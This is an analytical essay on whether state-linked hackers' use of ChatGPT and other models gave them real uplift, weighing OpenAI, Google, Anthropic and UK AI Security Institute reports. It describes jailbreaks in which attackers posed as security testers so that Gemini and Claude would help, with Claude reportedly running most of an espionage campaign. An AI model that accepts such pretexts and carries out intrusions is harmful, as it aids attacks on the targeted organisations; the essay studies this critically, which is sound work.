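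| Outside corroboration | Trellix described a campaign with a similar use of GitHub but different lures | Proofpoint and Volexity described a group with similar malware and targets; one account's email address had reportedly sent phishing |
| Attribution | None; OpenAI called the overlap consistent with North Korean hackers | Overlap with UTA0388 and signs of work for Chinese intelligence |
| Impact finding | No evidence that access "enabled novel capabilities beyond what is already publicly available" | Operators "primarily sought incremental efficiency in existing workflows"; no evidence of "capabilities beyond well-documented public techniques" |

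OpenAI used the phrase "incremental efficiency" only for the Chinese-language operators. It did not estimate what the Korean-language operators gained, so the claim that both groups made only incremental gains goes beyond what OpenAI reported.

Even in the Chinese-language case, "sought" describes what the operators wanted. OpenAI thought their advantage was "likely fewer language errors", along with faster routine code and quicker fixes when something failed, but it did not measure any of these. It also wrote that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities", without the usual qualifier "no evidence that". Investigators could be sure of that only if they had seen everything the operators got from the model and knew how the operators used it.

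### Novelty and gain

OpenAI said that the attackers used no new technique and that the model gave them nothing beyond public knowledge. It did not explicitly say that their gains were small, although the word "incremental" suggests it.

An old technique can require secret knowledge. For example, attackers have long exploited programming errors, but an unpublished error is still valuable to whoever finds it. Attackers can gain from new techniques or secret knowledge, but also from doing familiar things faster, more often or better.

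Suppose a hypothetical group sends 20 tailored phishing emails a day, each with a 1% chance of leading to a compromise. The group can expect one compromise every five days. If a chatbot lets the same staff write 60 emails a day of the same quality, the group can expect three compromises every five days without gaining any new technique or secret knowledge.

The example depends on a fixed success rate. The rate will fall if the extra emails are worse, or if the number of similar messages alerts the targets' security staff. At a third of 1%, 60 emails would produce no more successes than the original 20. Better language could instead raise the rate. OpenAI didn't publish the number of emails sent or the success rate for either cluster, so nobody can do this calculation for the real groups.

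The test of public knowledge is also easy to pass because trojans such as XenoRAT are freely available. A model could save a developer months of work on a similar trojan without providing anything that isn't already public.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described gains of this kind in real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software made for authorized security testing in which an AI model operates the hacking tools. The NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It still called the result "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

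The NCSC's evidence came from incidents that organizations had reported, not from a comparison of attackers with and without AI. It supports the claim that old methods can become more dangerous, but it doesn't show how much. The frameworks also make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had the right evidence to judge whether the model supplied anything beyond public knowledge, because it could read the conversations and compare the answers with public sources without knowing what the attackers did next. The examples OpenAI published, such as standard encryption and free scanning tools, fit its conclusion.

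To judge how much the operators gained, OpenAI would have needed to know how long the same tasks took them before they used ChatGPT, how many emails they sent and how many people fell for them, all of which happens outside ChatGPT. The Chinese-language operators were also interested in DeepSeek, so they may have done their routine work on ChatGPT and something more ambitious elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages.

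OpenAI could also describe only the accounts it had caught. One Chinese-language operator apparently made the mistake of registering with a phishing address. Operators who keep their addresses separate are harder to find, and they may also be better at using the model. The operators in a threat report are therefore likely to be more careless than average, which may partly explain why OpenAI described the Chinese-language operators as unsophisticated.

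Some attackers now work hard to avoid being caught. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk, along with intermediary services that give attackers anonymous access to the most capable paid models. A provider that bans one such account may not know how many others the same group uses.

OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts, prompts or refusals for either cluster, figures that would have helped outsiders judge how serious these problems were. OpenAI writes that the Chinese-language operators "primarily" sought efficiency, but readers can't tell whether that covers 60% of their requests or 99%, or what the rest were for.

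OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells ChatGPT, and would rather report that the model gave hackers nothing new than that it made them more dangerous. It chose the test, applied it and kept the conversations private. But it has since published less favourable judgements about its products. In 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is impartial, because a company may also benefit from telling customers how powerful its model is. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to ask for more data, but not enough reason to reject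 the finding.

### The attackers' mistakes

The hackers' visible mistakes are the best outside support for OpenAI's view that the gains were incremental. Proofpoint had found faulty malware, and Volexity emails that mixed languages. A chatbot could have pointed out most of these errors in seconds, so UTA0388 was clearly not getting all it could from the model, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have made it an elite team.

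But uplift is the difference between how well the group did with AI and how well it would have done without it, and the mistakes are evidence only of the first. Some of them may even result from a real gain. If AI lets a group write to people in languages it doesn't know, the group will make mistakes it couldn't have made before, but it may still reach more victims.

This defense is weaker for the Korean-language accounts. The embassy campaign was more careful, and its link to the accounts is uncertain.

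Researchers usually measure uplift with a control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this for computer-based biology tasks that could help people make weapons as well as medicines. It compared novices who could use language models with novices who could not, with human experts, and with models working alone. The novices had models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers also wanted to learn when more help stops making a difference and when it makes novices do worse.

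The results of a biology experiment can't be applied to hackers, but its design shows that OpenAI's evidence lacks a comparison with people who didn't have the model. A rougher comparison might still have been possible, such as how long the Chinese-language group took to produce each version of its backdoor before and after it opened the accounts. That would require dates that OpenAI has not published, and any difference could have other explanations, such as a new programmer joining the group.

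### What the model refused

OpenAI says in general terms that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, but the help that the operators got can make it unclear which requests those were. The Korean-language operators worked on password-stealing scripts with the model, and OpenAI says the Chinese-language ones used it to produce "ready-to-send phishing emails".

The answer depends on what counts as outright malicious. In the Russian-speaking case, OpenAI's standard was that a request had no legitimate use, and very few requests meet it. Security testers extract browser passwords to show clients how exposed they are, and conference organizers email professors they don't know. Under that standard, the model could refuse every outright malicious request and still help with much of an attack. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it sorted the requests. If investigators called a request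 outright malicious partly because the model had refused it, the claim that the model refused such requests would be close to circular.

The refusals may still have made a difference. Assembling malware from separate pieces of code, as the Russian-speaking operator likely did, takes skill. The refusals would have stopped someone who can't program and needs a finished keylogger. Such refusals therefore hinder beginners more than groups with their own developers, and both the Korean- and Chinese-language operators seem to have known how to program.

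Attackers can also make a malicious request look legitimate by lying about who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a hacking group it calls UNC2814 tell Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert, as part of a made-up story about testing routers and other devices for flaws. Rewording a request this way is one form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it would normally refuse.

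OpenAI has since reported refusal rates from its own jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't infer from these rates how often ChatGPT refused the operators in 2025, because the tests use prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, whereas the operators mostly asked for things that looked innocent. The rates do show that a company can report how often its models refuse instead of writing "consistently".

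OpenAI also says that Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. This deals with the gray zone more directly, since Astra may refuse a suspicious user an answer that it would give an ordinary programmer. But it works only once OpenAI suspects the account.

### Whether the finding still describes AI-assisted hacking

A month after OpenAI's report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a very different operation by GTG-1002, which Anthropic considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the hackers persuaded Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The targets were about 30 organizations, including technology companies,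 financial institutions and government agencies.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's description of attackers adding AI to old routines was too narrow to cover all state-backed hacking, because GTG-1002 had built its workflow around AI. The description could still be accurate for the accounts OpenAI had seen, which belonged to other operators who used ChatGPT, while GTG-1002 used another company's model.

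Anthropic's figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not the uplift it provided. A group with enough staff might have attacked the same 30 organizations without Claude, but more slowly and at greater cost. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was reporting on its own product from records that outsiders can't read.

Google's report of May 2026 has the clearest example of something that would have failed OpenAI's public-knowledge test. Google found criminals preparing for large-scale attacks with a zero-day exploit, which is code that targets a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google worked with the maker to disclose the flaw and may have stopped the criminals in time.

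Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. It had the attackers' code but not their conversations, the reverse of OpenAI's position. The code contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which people writing an exploit for themselves would have little reason to add. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw. Google also cited the type of flaw as evidence that a model had helped find it. The developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program. Language models are better at detecting such contradictions than traditional scanning tools, which mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, though a human expert could also have found this one.

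Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. This may be another gain without novelty, since the flaws were already public. Yet Google found that attackers most often use language models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. The banned ChatGPT accounts fit that pattern, but their requests from 2025 don't represent the most advanced uses a year later.

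In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of what the newest models can do by themselves. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but this one had strong defenses and no deliberate way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

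| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

Constantin reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute thought the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the "Critical" threshold.

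The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also didn't measure how much the models help human attackers, because none took part, with or without the models.

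The Korean- and Chinese-language operators had nothing comparable in 2025. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model they could have used, never broke into Zero Energy. So the ChatGPT of 2025 very probably could not have run an attack like this for them, but it could have saved them a lot of time on emails and code.
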